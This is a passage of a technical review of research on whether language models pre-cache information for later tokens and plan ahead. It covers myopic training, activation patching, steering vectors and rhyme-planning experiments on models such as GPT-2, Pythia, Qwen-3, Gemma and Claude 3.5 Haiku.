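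The gap is what later positions lose when the model ignores the future, minus what present positions gain. Wu and colleagues call the gain the myopia bonus and the loss the myopia malus. In an invented example, ignoring the future improves present predictions by 0.50 in total and worsens later ones by 0.52, so the gap is 0.02. The gap is also 0.02 if present predictions don't improve and later ones worsen by 0.02. But in the first case, ordinary training has diverted a lot of capacity to later tokens for almost no overall benefit.

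Measuring the bonus and malus directly would take a number of training runs that grows with the length of the text. Wu and colleagues measure something more manageable, the local myopia bonus of a given model with weights $\theta^*$:

$$\hat{c}(\theta^*) = \max_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big( \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \dots, \theta^*, \theta) \Big).$$

The given model computes the states at earlier positions, and a second set of weights is used only at the present position. The bonus is how much better this second set predicts the next token. If the given model predicts the next token less accurately because it also computes information for later ones, replacement weights that don't have to do both should perform noticeably better.

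Both measures can miss some pre-caching. If a feature helps only with later tokens, a hidden state with thousands of entries may be able to store it without displacing anything, and the local bonus is then zero. If later positions could also have computed the feature without making their predictions worse, the gap is zero too, even though the feature would still satisfy the purpose claim.

### Blocking the gradients through keys and values

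An attention head computes a query at the current position, and a key and a value at each position it can read from. It compares the query with the keys to get weights, and returns the weighted average of the values. An earlier position can influence a later one only through these keys and values, so during training, a prediction error at the later position can change the earlier position's computation only through them.

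Wu and colleagues block that path by changing what position $i$ reads. For a head with queries $q$, keys $k$ and values $v$, the output at position $i$ becomes

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{1}{\tilde{Z}_i} \Big( e^{q_i^\top k_i}\, v_i + \sum_{j<i} e^{q_i^\top \tilde{k}_j}\, \tilde{v}_j \Big),$$

where $\tilde{Z}_i$ makes the weights add up to one. The head computes $\tilde{k}_j$ and $\tilde{v}_j$ from a detached copy of the earlier hidden state, which has the same numbers but which the backward pass treats as a constant. For any given weights, the model therefore makes exactly the predictions it would make with ordinary attention. Only the updates to the weights differ.

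The matrices that turn an earlier state into a key and a value still receive gradients from the later error. Training can therefore improve how position $i$ extracts information from earlier states, but it can't change those states to help position $i$. Rofin and colleagues describe a stricter version that stops the gradient after the keys and values, so the later error doesn't train those matrices either. This may partly explain why they found such a large gap between myopic and ordinary models on simple children's stories (a loss of 3.29 against 2.53).

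The same construction gives the "local myopic" model needed for the local bonus if the past keys and values come from a frozen ordinary model. Setting them to zero instead gives what Wu and colleagues call a transformer bigram, a baseline that uses only the current token.

They also prove that gradient descent without the off-diagonal terms converges to a myopic solution. The proof assumes that the losses are smooth and strongly convex, and that the model depends more on the present position's weights than on those of earlier positions. Transformers don't have convex losses, so the theorem gives a reason to use the method but doesn't guarantee that it works on a language model.

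Myopic training also keeps the weights shared across positions, so even a myopic model may hold features that don't help it predict the next token. The myopia gap doesn't count these features as pre-caching.

### Why the sine task needs pre-caching

In the sine task, the model must sum $\sin(10x)$ over the ten previous inputs whenever the switch is on. Wu and colleagues used a model with only two layers and 128-dimensional hidden states. In each layer, the attention heads run before the MLP.

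With pre-caching, a small two-layer model can do the task. The first layer's MLP computes $\sin(10x_n)$, a function of one number, at position $n$. The second layer's attention then collects the ten stored sines, which are easy to add. Without the stored sines, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute a function of all ten in a single MLP, which is much harder for a network of the same size. A deeper or much wider network might manage it, so the task forces pre-caching only when the model is small.

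Wu and colleagues trained ordinary and myopic models on 30 million sequences for each value of $p$, the probability that the switch is on. The table gives the models' Huber loss, which resembles squared error for small mistakes but grows more slowly for large ones. The researchers divided the loss by $p$ so that a rarely used switch doesn't make the task look easy.

| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
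|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26. The myopic models barely improve on that, and they don't improve on it at all when the switch is always on. At $p = 0.3$, the myopic model's loss is more than 300 times that of the ordinarily trained model. Ordinary training does worst at $p = 0.01$, where most of the stored sines go unused, but even there its loss is less than a tenth of the myopic model's.

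Linear probes on the ordinary models show where the sines appear:

- Before the first layer, the state at position $n$ gives the probe only $x_n$.
- After the first layer, the probe can recover $\sin(10x_n)$, but none of the sines from earlier positions.
- After the second layer, it can recover $\sin(10x_n)$ and the sines of all ten previous inputs.

This matches the pre-caching solution layer by layer. Wu and colleagues also correlated each entry of the hidden state with each sine. After the second layer, the ten earlier sines had the same pattern of correlations, as they should if the state holds their sum along one direction. The current sine and many of the raw inputs lay along other directions, apparently left over from earlier layers. In the myopic models, the correlations looked more like a crude computation of everything in the second layer.

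The probe can't be computing the sines by itself, which is a common concern with powerful probes. The correlation between $x$ and $\sin(10x)$ is below $10^{-20}$ for these inputs, so a linear probe that sees only $x_n$ can't predict the sines. Few probing experiments on real text can rule this out as clearly.

In a less artificial example, Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, written with the ones digit first and padded with zeros. When the first number had four digits and the second eight, the ordinary model got 99% of the answers exactly right and the myopic one got 26%. When the first had eight digits and the second four, the ordinary model got 51% and the myopic one 41%. Both models were near perfect when either number had three digits or fewer.

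They then trained models on numbers of up to five digits and varied the padding. Lengthening it from five digits to ten improved the ordinary model, which then got 99% of five-by-five-digit products right, but the myopic model's score on those products fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model uses the padding positions for intermediate work, as other researchers had found with meaningless filler tokens. Myopic training doesn't reward such work, and the longer input makes it harder for attention to find the right digits.

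### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. The losses below are cross-entropies, meaning the average surprisal of the actual next token.

| Model | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
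| Local myopic (past states from the ordinary model) | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram (no access to the past) | 5.33 |

The estimated myopia gap is 0.12. In natural-log units, which are usual for this measure, this means the myopic model gives the correct token about 11% less probability on average (taking the geometric mean). The gap is real but small compared with the benefit of access to earlier positions, which lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 relative to the bigram. The myopic model gets 1.93 of that, or 94%, from states that training never adjusted for later use. This result is the best single piece of evidence for the by-product view.

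The local myopia bonus is 0.02, so the ordinary model seems to lose very little next-token accuracy by computing information useful for later tokens. The definition uses the best possible replacement weights, but one training run finds only good ones, so the true bonus could be somewhat higher.

Wu and colleagues also compared the ordinary and myopic models position by position on a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books. The myopic model did better at the start of a sequence but quickly fell behind as the context grew longer. They attribute its early lead to being able to devote all its capacity to the next token, and its later deficit to the lack of pre-cached information in the states it reads. Over the whole sample, the loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one.

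This pattern makes the short sequences important. In a 64-token text, a stored feature can be useful at no more than 63 later positions, and many of the positions included in the average come early, where the myopic model does relatively well. The gap might well be larger for a model that reads thousands of tokens, but the GPT-2 experiment can't show whether it is.

### Does pre-caching grow with size?

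GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and Wu and colleagues suspected that larger models would benefit more from pre-caching. They compared ordinary and myopic training on eight models from Pythia, a series of open models built the same way at different sizes. The eight ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap in loss between the two kinds of training grew with model size. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

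Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the finished Pythia models because their dataset, 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, was too small to train the larger ones from scratch. The off-diagonal terms had therefore already shaped every model throughout its original training. Some pre-cached features probably survived the myopic fine-tuning, which would make the measured gap too small. The fine-tuning may also have disrupted models that relied on such features without giving them time to learn the best myopic substitute, which would make the gap too large. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, or whether the balance changes with model size.

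The training settings also changed with size. The 70- and 160-million-parameter models used batches of 512 sequences, and the 2.8-billion-parameter model used batches of 64. The largest model therefore got about 156,000 updates from the same 10 million sequences, while the other two got about 19,500. Its learning rate was also different. The two smaller models had identical settings, so the settings can't explain the growth from 70 to 160 million parameters. Beyond 160 million, the effect of size is mixed up with the effect of more updates.

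Wu and colleagues also compared two parts of the gradient at checkpoints from Pythia-410M's original training: the part from each position's own prediction and the part from predictions at later positions. The first was always larger. This supports the by-product view only weakly, because a small gradient that keeps the same direction over many updates can change the weights more than a large one that keeps changing direction.

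Hanna and Ameisen found a trend in the same direction with a different test. In Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, latent planning became more common with scale, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models had the beginnings of a planning mechanism. On rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. These results don't confirm the Pythia trend, because myopic training would also reward a model for representing "accountant" when that helps it predict "an" as the next token. This kind of latent planning could therefore grow with size even if pre-caching didn't.

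### Separating the two jobs at larger scale

Wu and colleagues published their results in 2024, and Rofin and colleagues repeated them with tiny models. The closest thing to a larger follow-up is *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026), in which Monea, Godey and colleagues take a different approach. They start from the same split of the gradient into a part for the present prediction and a part for later ones. They argue that the two parts compete when both must pass through the same hidden state, and test this by separating them.

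Their transformer processes an extra token after every token of the text. The model predicts the next token at the extra token, and later positions can use the extra token's state only within a short distance, 64 tokens in the main experiments. The original token's state stays available to all later positions. Training therefore shapes the original token's state mostly for later use and the extra token's state mostly for predicting the next token.

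The extra token also gives the model more computation, which could lower the loss by itself. To check this, Monea and colleagues trained a control called Delayed State. It has the same extra token, but that token's state is the one that stays available, so one state again does both jobs. They trained all the models from scratch on 20 billion tokens with a context of 4,096 tokens, 64 times as long as Wu and colleagues' sequences. The table gives the loss on held-out text.

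| Parameters | Ordinary | Delayed State | Separate states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.810 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.470 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

Separate states beat the ordinary transformer by 0.042 at the smallest size and 0.068 at the largest. Monea and colleagues stress that this advantage widens with scale. But the advantage over Delayed State is the better measure of what separation itself contributes, and it stays at about 0.02 from one end of the table to the other. Nearly all the widening comes from the extra computation. So the experiment is evidence that the two jobs conflict, and gives little reason to think that the conflict gets worse as models grow, at least up to 1.7 billion parameters. (The results in the table come from one training run each.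 A check with three random seeds at 131 million parameters, on half as much text, gave the same ordering.)

If the best features for predicting the next token were also exactly the best for predicting later ones, separating the jobs should bring no benefit beyond that of the extra computation. The benefit of 0.02 therefore makes the strict form of breadcrumbs look false. But this benefit is small, the same size as GPT-2's local myopia bonus, so it fits the weaker claim that lookahead is mostly a by-product.

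Monea and colleagues also measured how the gradient varies with distance. For a position $i$ and a distance $k$, they computed

$$r(i, k) = \frac{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_{i+k} \rVert}{\lVert \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i \rVert},$$

the size of the gradient from the error $k$ tokens later relative to that from the position's own error. They averaged this over 8,000 positions for distances up to 512 tokens. At every distance, the ratio was higher for the original tokens than in an ordinary transformer, and lower for the extra tokens. The design does seem to route the two kinds of gradient to different states.

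The model also relies on its stored states. When Monea and colleagues limited the trained models to the 64 most recent stored states, the loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much with separate states as with Delayed State.

None of this replicates myopic training. The myopia gap measures how well the model predicts at later positions using states that training never adjusted for them. Monea and colleagues measure how much the model improves when some states are largely free to serve later positions. A model could improve a little with that freedom and still do much worse if trained without any gradients from later positions, as the small models in the sine task would. The size of the myopia gap is still unknown for a large model trained from scratch on long texts.

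### What the test costs, and what it leaves out for a finished model

Myopic training takes a lot of compute. Each training sequence takes about three forward-pass equivalents, so one GPT-2 run on 4.6 million sequences takes nearly 14 million. Measuring the myopia gap requires an ordinary run and a myopic one. Measuring the local bonus requires another run, in which the frozen model also processes every sequence to supply the past states. For each Pythia model, the two fine-tuning runs take about 60 million equivalents in total, some 50,000 times as many as Ma and Rui needed for their rhyme probes. Measuring the exact myopia gap for a large commercial model would require retraining it under the myopic rule, and Rofin and colleagues point out that most interpretability work uses finished models because of the cost of retraining.

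Someone with only the finished weights has a few partial substitutes. They can fine-tune the model, as Wu and colleagues did with Pythia, though there are doubts about what the resulting gap means. They can estimate the model's local myopia bonus, but that requires training a second network of the same size. Splitting the gradient on a given text takes far less compute. One ordinary and one myopic pass, each with its backward pass, take about as much as six forward passes. The split shows how further training would change the weights, but doesn't identify which of the model's features came from earlier updates of the same kind.

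Wu and colleagues suggest that if the gap turns out to be small, developers could deliberately train myopic models, which might be safer or easier to interpret because all their computation would serve to predict the next token. The shared weights weaken this argument a little, and the multiplication results suggest that myopic training could greatly reduce performance on any task that needs long intermediate work.

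For the couplets, the main limitation is that the gap is an average over all the tokens in a large body of text. A gap of 0.12 could mean a slight loss at every token or a large loss at a few. Rhyming words are a tiny share of MS MARCO, so a model could pre-cache every rhyme at every line break and the average would hardly change. Testing whether the "-ight" information in a particular newline state has any effect requires intervening on that state.

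## The view that only a change in later output counts

On this view, the "-ight" information in a newline state matters only if changing it changes what the model later writes, and a probe can't determine whether it does. Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning, if it happens at all, is a mechanism, so its definition should include claims that researchers can test by intervening. They object that most earlier researchers looked inside models for signs of a goal and, on finding one, concluded that the model was planning.

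The view also fits the worry about hidden scheming, because information that never affects a model's output can't help the model carry out a plan, no matter how well a probe reads it.

### The full patching sweep

A full patching sweep is the thorough way to find which hidden states affect the output. The researcher saves every hidden state from the corrupt run, then reruns the clean prompt once for each layer and position, substituting one saved state each time and recording how the output changes. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. The researcher repeats this for more prompt pairs and averages the results.

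The outcome is a grid of effects with layers along one side and positions along the other, on which any planning sites stand out.

Zhang and Nanda (2023) found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* that the grid depends a good deal on the choice of corrupt prompt. (They patched in the opposite direction, from the clean run into the corrupt one.) Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its important words. Others swap those words for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping, because noise can push the model into states it never reaches on real text.

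They saw signs of this in GPT-2 small, which had to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". The attention heads that copy the name normally give "Mary" a weight of 0.58. With noise on the second "John", they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John", so the noise had disrupted the copying itself. When they tested factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was two to five times higher with noise than with swapped words. Couplet tests avoid this problem because they change "fright" to "fear" instead of adding noise.

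The measure of change matters too. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that the model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For the couplet, let $D$ be the logit of "night" minus the logit of "appear". Adapted to patches from the corrupt run into the clean one, their normalised effect is

$$E = \frac{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{patched}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}.$$

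If $D$ is 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupt run and 1 in the patched run (invented numbers), then $E = 5/10$, and the patch has moved $D$ to halfway between its clean and corrupt values.

Raw probabilities can hide effects. In one of Zhang and Nanda's corrupt runs, the right answer had a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and in their sweep they missed an attention head that lowers the right answer's probability. KL divergence, which measures how much two whole probability distributions differ, avoids this problem, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the rhyme.

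A sweep over 64 layers, 20 positions and 5 prompt pairs needs $64 \times 20 \times 5 = 6{,}400$ patched runs, on top of the ten unpatched ones. If the model writes 20 continuations after each patch, to average over random sampling, it writes 128,000 in total. Suppose each continuation has ten tokens and reuses the computation for a 20-token prompt. Each patch then takes the equivalent of one forward pass over the prompt, plus ten more for the 200 continuation tokens. The whole sweep takes about 70,000 such passes, nearly 60 times as many as Ma and Rui's probes needed.

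For couplets, most of the 6,400 patched runs are unnecessary. Attention is causal, so the states before the first differing word are identical in the two runs, and swapping them changes nothing. If the first lines differ only in "fright" and "fear" and the prompt ends at the line break, Gemma's tokenisation leaves three positions to patch: the word, the comma and the line break. This reduces the number of patched runs to 960. Prompts that differ near the start still need patching at almost every position.

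Patching several layers together would save more, but the effects don't simply add up. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the MLP outputs of three, five or ten neighbouring layers at once, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the separate effects. (Gradient estimates save far more, though they only approximate the grid.)

### Fixed text or free writing

After patching the newline state, the researcher can supply the second line or let the model write it.

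To score a fixed continuation, the researcher appends "and hoped that dawn would end the" and compares the logits of "night" and "appear" as the next word. This takes one run per patch and has no sampling noise. The appended words are the same with and without the patch, so the patch can affect the logits only through attention. However, the line suits "night", while "appear" is a verb and can't follow "the". The patch might have led the model to write a good line ending in "appear", and this test would miss it. A low score on fixed text is therefore weak evidence that the state doesn't matter.

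Letting the model write freely leaves both routes open and directly tests whether its later output changes. It also takes more compute, and with 20 continuations for one patch, the standard error on the rhyme rate can still be as high as 11 percentage points.

Letting the patched model write freely doesn't show which route produced the effect. To find out, one can remove the last word of the line it wrote and have the unpatched model finish the line. If the unpatched model produces the new rhyme, the text route is enough to produce it. If it produces the old rhyme, the new one depended on the patched state, which later positions reach by attention. Both of the larger studies below use a version of this check.

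### Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for the causal view comes from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study which includes a couplet rhyming "grab it" with "rabbit". They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to stand in for the MLPs of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and traced the word "rabbit" back to the features that contributed to it.

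Important parts of the circuit were active at the newline, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for candidate words, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for sound and meaning combining only at the last moment to favour "rabbit".

The transcoder only approximates Haiku, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this account by intervening on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which also changed the wording before the rhyme. They then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while injecting a "green" feature from a different poem, at one position after another. This changed the final word's probability only when applied at the newline. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture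 for Prolepsis?*, reports that in a test on 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the new line 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as existence proofs. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some of them or because Haiku doesn't always plan. Their tracing method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose their published cases from those successes. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Haiku's weights are private.

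Training a transcoder also takes a lot of compute. Hanna and Ameisen note that transcoders train on up to billions of tokens. Running a language model over one billion tokens takes as much compute as 50 million runs over a 20-token prompt, roughly 700 times the sampled sweep above, and training the transcoder itself adds to that. Once trained, though, a transcoder works for any prompt, whereas a sweep has to be repeated for each new pair.

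Jacopin tried to reproduce the result on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, two small open models that have public cross-layer transcoders. In one test, Gemma had to finish a four-line poem whose third line ended in "about". Jacopin suppressed the "-out" features and injected one for "around" at each of 31 positions in turn. The probability of "around" stayed near $5 \times 10^{-8}$ at every position except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

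Jacopin first described this as a replication of the planning site, then corrected the paper in July 2026. In these models, the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt and had no effect at the newline. At the last token, the model is predicting the rhyming word as its next token, so the result doesn't involve lookahead. At most it suggests that small models don't use the newline as Haiku does.

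### Latent planning in the Qwen-3 models

Hanna and Ameisen define planning with two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to output a particular token or concept at least two tokens ahead. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that the token fits.

They tested this on Qwen-3, a family of open models, using three tasks in which a short function word must agree with a later content word.

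| Task | Example | Next word | Planned word | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el / la (Spanish) | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es | el | pulpo (octopus) | 411 |

Every model handled "a" and "are", the commoner answers. The difference between sizes showed in the rarer ones:

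| Parameters | Predicts "an" when needed | Predicts "is" when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | Never | Fails |
| 4 billion | Sometimes | Just below chance |
| 8 billion | More often | Always |
| 14 billion | Over 80% of the time | Always |

The smaller models could do the arithmetic, but they didn't use the answer to choose the verb before it. When Hanna and Ameisen supplied the wrong verb, those models still gave the right number, producing phrases like "there are 1 dog".

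Hanna and Ameisen looked for a mechanism using existing single-layer transcoders, which are simpler than the one built for Haiku. At the word "is" in the accountant example, the 14-billion-parameter model had active features for "accountant". Setting such features to zero made the model less likely to choose "an" in cases it had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Multiplying randomly chosen active features brought no such improvement, so the gain didn't come from merely disturbing the state.

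Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the vector for "accountant" happens to point partly towards "an". They repeated the experiment with all the other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. The effects became much weaker, so most of the influence seems to pass through intermediate features that promote "a" or "an".

Results were weaker on the Spanish task. Even the larger models predicted "la" in at most about 60% of the cases that needed it, and interventions had little effect, mostly because the researchers found few planning features to intervene on. The evidence for planning is therefore strongest for English agreement, where the planned word comes only two tokens ahead.

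Hanna and Ameisen used couplets to test planning over longer distances. They generated 985 first lines and had the models complete the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time. They then steered the models at the end of the first line, multiplying the features for the line's original rhyme by −3 and adding those for a different rhyme at seven times their natural strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which satisfies the first condition.

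To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word of each second line and had the model generate it again. With steering on, the model was as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original line as after the line it had written under steering, so the new wording had not made the new rhyme more likely. With steering off, the model returned to the original rhyme after the steered line nearly 60% of the time. Steering therefore influenced the rhyme mainly through attention, with little contribution from the words in between.

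The circuits are consistent with this. The model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching end of a line cause attention heads to attend to the first line and retrieve its sound. Hanna and Ameisen found occasional features that prepare a short phrase, such as one for "night" that leads the model to write "in the night". But when they steered on such features in ordinary stories, at most 10% of outputs contained the feature's word, stayed coherent and had wording adapted to it.

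### Steering with averages

The transcoders take the most resources in these experiments, and Maar and colleagues do not use them. They also divide planning into a forward and a backward part. They call planning implicit if the plan is in hidden states and not written out. They call it successful if the plan helps cause the goal word and the words in between make that word more likely.

Their intervention is a steering vector. They chose ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ing", and had another language model write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines per family to compute averages and kept 20 for testing. To steer from family $A$ to family $B$ at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, they add

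$$s_{A \to B} = 1.5\left(\bar h_i^{\ell}(B) - \bar h_i^{\ell}(A)\right),$$

where $\bar h_i^{\ell}(A)$ is the average state over the lines in family $A$. They add it at one token only, either the last word of the first line or the newline. They chose 1.5 because values slightly above 1 worked more consistently, perhaps by making up for errors in the estimated direction.

Steering is closely related to patching. If the multiplier is 1 and each average contains just one prompt, adding the vector to the run on prompt $A$ gives $h(A) + h(B) - h(A) = h(B)$, which is exactly a patch. Averaging over many lines should cancel much of what is specific to a single line and keep what the lines in a family share.

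Maar and colleagues used 20 pairs of rhyme families and let the models write freely. For each pair, a model wrote a second line 50 times for each of 20 test prompts, with and without steering. They measured forward planning by comparing how often the steered lines ended in the target rhyme with how often the model rhymed without steering.

Their regeneration metric measures backward planning. They take a finished second line, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", remove its last word, and have the model generate a new one without the first line. There is no longer a first line to rhyme with, so if the model produces "-ick" words unusually often, the rest of the line must make them more likely. For comparison, they measure how often words from other rhyme families come up by chance. They apply the same test to lines written under steering and count words from the target rhyme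 family.

They also fed in couplets that the model had written without steering. At every position of the second line, they compared the next-token predictions with and without the vector. One score is the share of positions where the top prediction changes, and another is the share where the KL divergence exceeds 1. Because the text doesn't change, these scores measure only the effect that reaches the second line through attention.

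They ran these tests on 23 models of 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Without steering, regeneration was above chance in every model. Steering at the last word of the first line also worked in every model, and usually produced the target rhyme about as often as the model rhymed normally. The clearest exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly even without steering. Regeneration rates for steered lines were close to those for unsteered lines. Larger models and instruction-trained models generally scored higher.

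Maar and colleagues conclude from this that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters. But steering at the last word is weak evidence of a plan, because replacing the sound in that state is a little like changing the word in the prompt. The model could make no use of the new sound until it generates the rhyming word. Steering at the newline is much better evidence, and it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

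In Gemma2 9B, they traced how the newline's influence spreads. Two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to the last word and the newline throughout the second line. The researchers tested four couplets, each at a point where the steered and unsteered versions diverge. Without adding the vector, they set only these two heads' outputs to what they would have been under steering. This reproduced 59% to 93% of the shift in logits.

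The models were less able to plan a particular word. Steering between "night" and "light" changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. These models seem to anticipate a sound more than a specific word, whereas Haiku had features for "rabbit" itself.

The question-answering test uses the same method. Maar and colleagues paired nouns that need different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggest one or the other. They computed steering vectors from 13 questions per noun and applied them near the end of new questions. When they steered an "eye" question towards "heart", the models wrote "heart" more often and chose "a" over "an" more often. The articles shifted as expected in all 23 models. On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, though, steering raised the target noun to only a fraction of its normal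 frequency. Maar and colleagues suspect that the answer is spread over several positions and layers.

A smaller experiment on Gemma3 27B separated the two routes. In one question, 4 of 7 keys were lost and the model had to give the number left, in an answer starting "Now there". Steering towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers put "is" into the text without steering, the model never answered "1". For this question, the vector therefore changed the number through attention as well as through the verb. The result was unusually good, since across the test questions the number switched only 9% of the time in one direction and never in the other.

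The two studies seem to disagree about backward planning in couplets, even though both include Qwen-3 models. This is partly because they treated the first line differently. Hanna and Ameisen kept it in the prompt when they had the model supply the last word again, so attention could retrieve the rhyme from there and mask any help from the wording. Maar and colleagues removed it, which makes their test sensitive to small effects of the wording. Perhaps the words in between usually make the rhyme slightly more likely but rarely determine it.

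The regeneration metric doesn't separate the effect of a line's sound from the effect of its subject. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably more often about darkness, stars and lamps than lines that end in "boat". A second line on the same subject would be more likely to use "-ight" words even if the model had planned nothing. Steering doesn't fully remove this problem, since an average over "-ight" lines may reflect their typical subjects as well as their sound.

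The vectors take little compute to build. Ten families with 85 lines each need 850 forward-pass equivalents, which supply the averages for every layer and both positions, and the most capable models needed only a few lines per family. Testing takes more compute because, with 20 pairs and 1,000 couplets each, a model writes 20,000 steered second lines for a single choice of layer and position. Maar and colleagues also searched for the layer and position where steering worked best. At the same sample size, searching all 62 layers of Gemma3 27B at two positions would take about 2.5 million continuations, so such a search is practical only with far fewer samples. The project's page on Manifund, a funding platform, puts the compute cost of the experiments at roughly 600 to 800 dollars.

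### What an intervention at one position shows

A successful intervention shows that changing the state at that position affects later computation. It doesn't show that the model relies on that state when it runs without intervention.

The four-token language shows how steering can make a state look like a planning site even though the model hardly uses it. Suppose again that the first letter is A or B and that the state at the dash holds a copy of it. The head that predicts the last letter weighs the earlier positions by how strongly each signals a letter. Let position 1 have a score of 4 and the copy at the dash a score of 1. After the softmax, the head gives 95% of its weight to position 1 and 5% to the dash. If we patch the dash state from a B text into an A text, the model still writes "a". But if we add a "B" vector strong enough to raise the score at the dash to 5, the dash gets 73%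 of the weight and the model writes "b".

Something similar may have happened in Jacopin's experiment on Llama 3.2 1B. Without intervention, this model rhymes unreliably, and candidate rhymes appear in its middle layers but fade before the output. Yet injecting a feature for "that" gave the word a probability of 0.777. The injection shows that the last layers can turn such a feature into a word, but the model often doesn't produce the feature on its own.

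A patched state is less artificial because the model computed it, though for a different prompt. In the patched run, the state at the newline may signal "-ear" while the state at the last word still signals "-ight", a conflict that no ordinary text produces. Patching also transfers everything else in the donor state, such as the subject and rhythm of its line. Closely matched prompts limit this, which is another reason to change only one word.

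Some controls make an artefact less likely. Hanna and Ameisen multiplied random features, and Lindsey and colleagues repeated their intervention at other positions. Removing information also gives stronger evidence than adding it. Zeroing the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. The model had activated those features itself, so it must have been using them, unless the zeroing did more general damage.

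A failed intervention is no easier to interpret. When a researcher patches a position at one layer, attention heads in that layer and below have already read the original states there. Hanna and Ameisen avoid this by replacing a position's states at all layers at once when they check whether a model uses what a probe finds. Even then, another position may hold the same information. In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues blocked attention from the second line of a couplet to the first line's last word, to the newline, or to both. The model planned well unless both were blocked. A model may therefore use the newline state in every couplet and still write the right rhyme when that state is missing.

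The choice of method also matters. Jacopin tried six methods that don't use a transcoder, including steering vectors and activation patching, to redirect rhymes in Gemma 2 2B. None ever produced the target word. Maar and colleagues used plain averages to steer all 23 of their models, including some with only 1 billion parameters.

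## How much of a probe's success comes from the context or from the probe

Suppose a probe on the newline state of the "fright" couplet predicts "night". The state may already encode the rhyme the model will produce, but the probe could also succeed without any lookahead by the model. "Night" may be the most common rhyming word in the couplets. The newline state may hold a copy of "fright", and the probe may have learned which words usually follow it. With enough parameters and examples, the probe may even have learned to rhyme by itself. Researchers use several controls for these possibilities, and each rules out only some of them.

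### Predicting the later token from the text alone

The simplest controls predict later tokens without the hidden state, so they don't require running the language model. A unigram baseline always predicts the most common token, so a probe that beats it must be using something about the particular text. An n-gram baseline predicts from the last few tokens, using counts from a large body of text.

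The bigram table in *Future Lens* uses only one token, such as "in", while the hidden state at "in" can include information from all of "Madison Square Garden is located in". A probe can therefore beat the table by reading a copy of "Garden" from that state. A fairer baseline would use the same text as the language model.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score of a text-only baseline the floor, and the best score that the full input allows the ceiling. The probe's score $R$ can then be expressed as a share of the distance between them:

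$$U = \frac{R_{\text{probe}} - R_{\text{floor}}}{R_{\text{ceiling}} - R_{\text{floor}}}.$$

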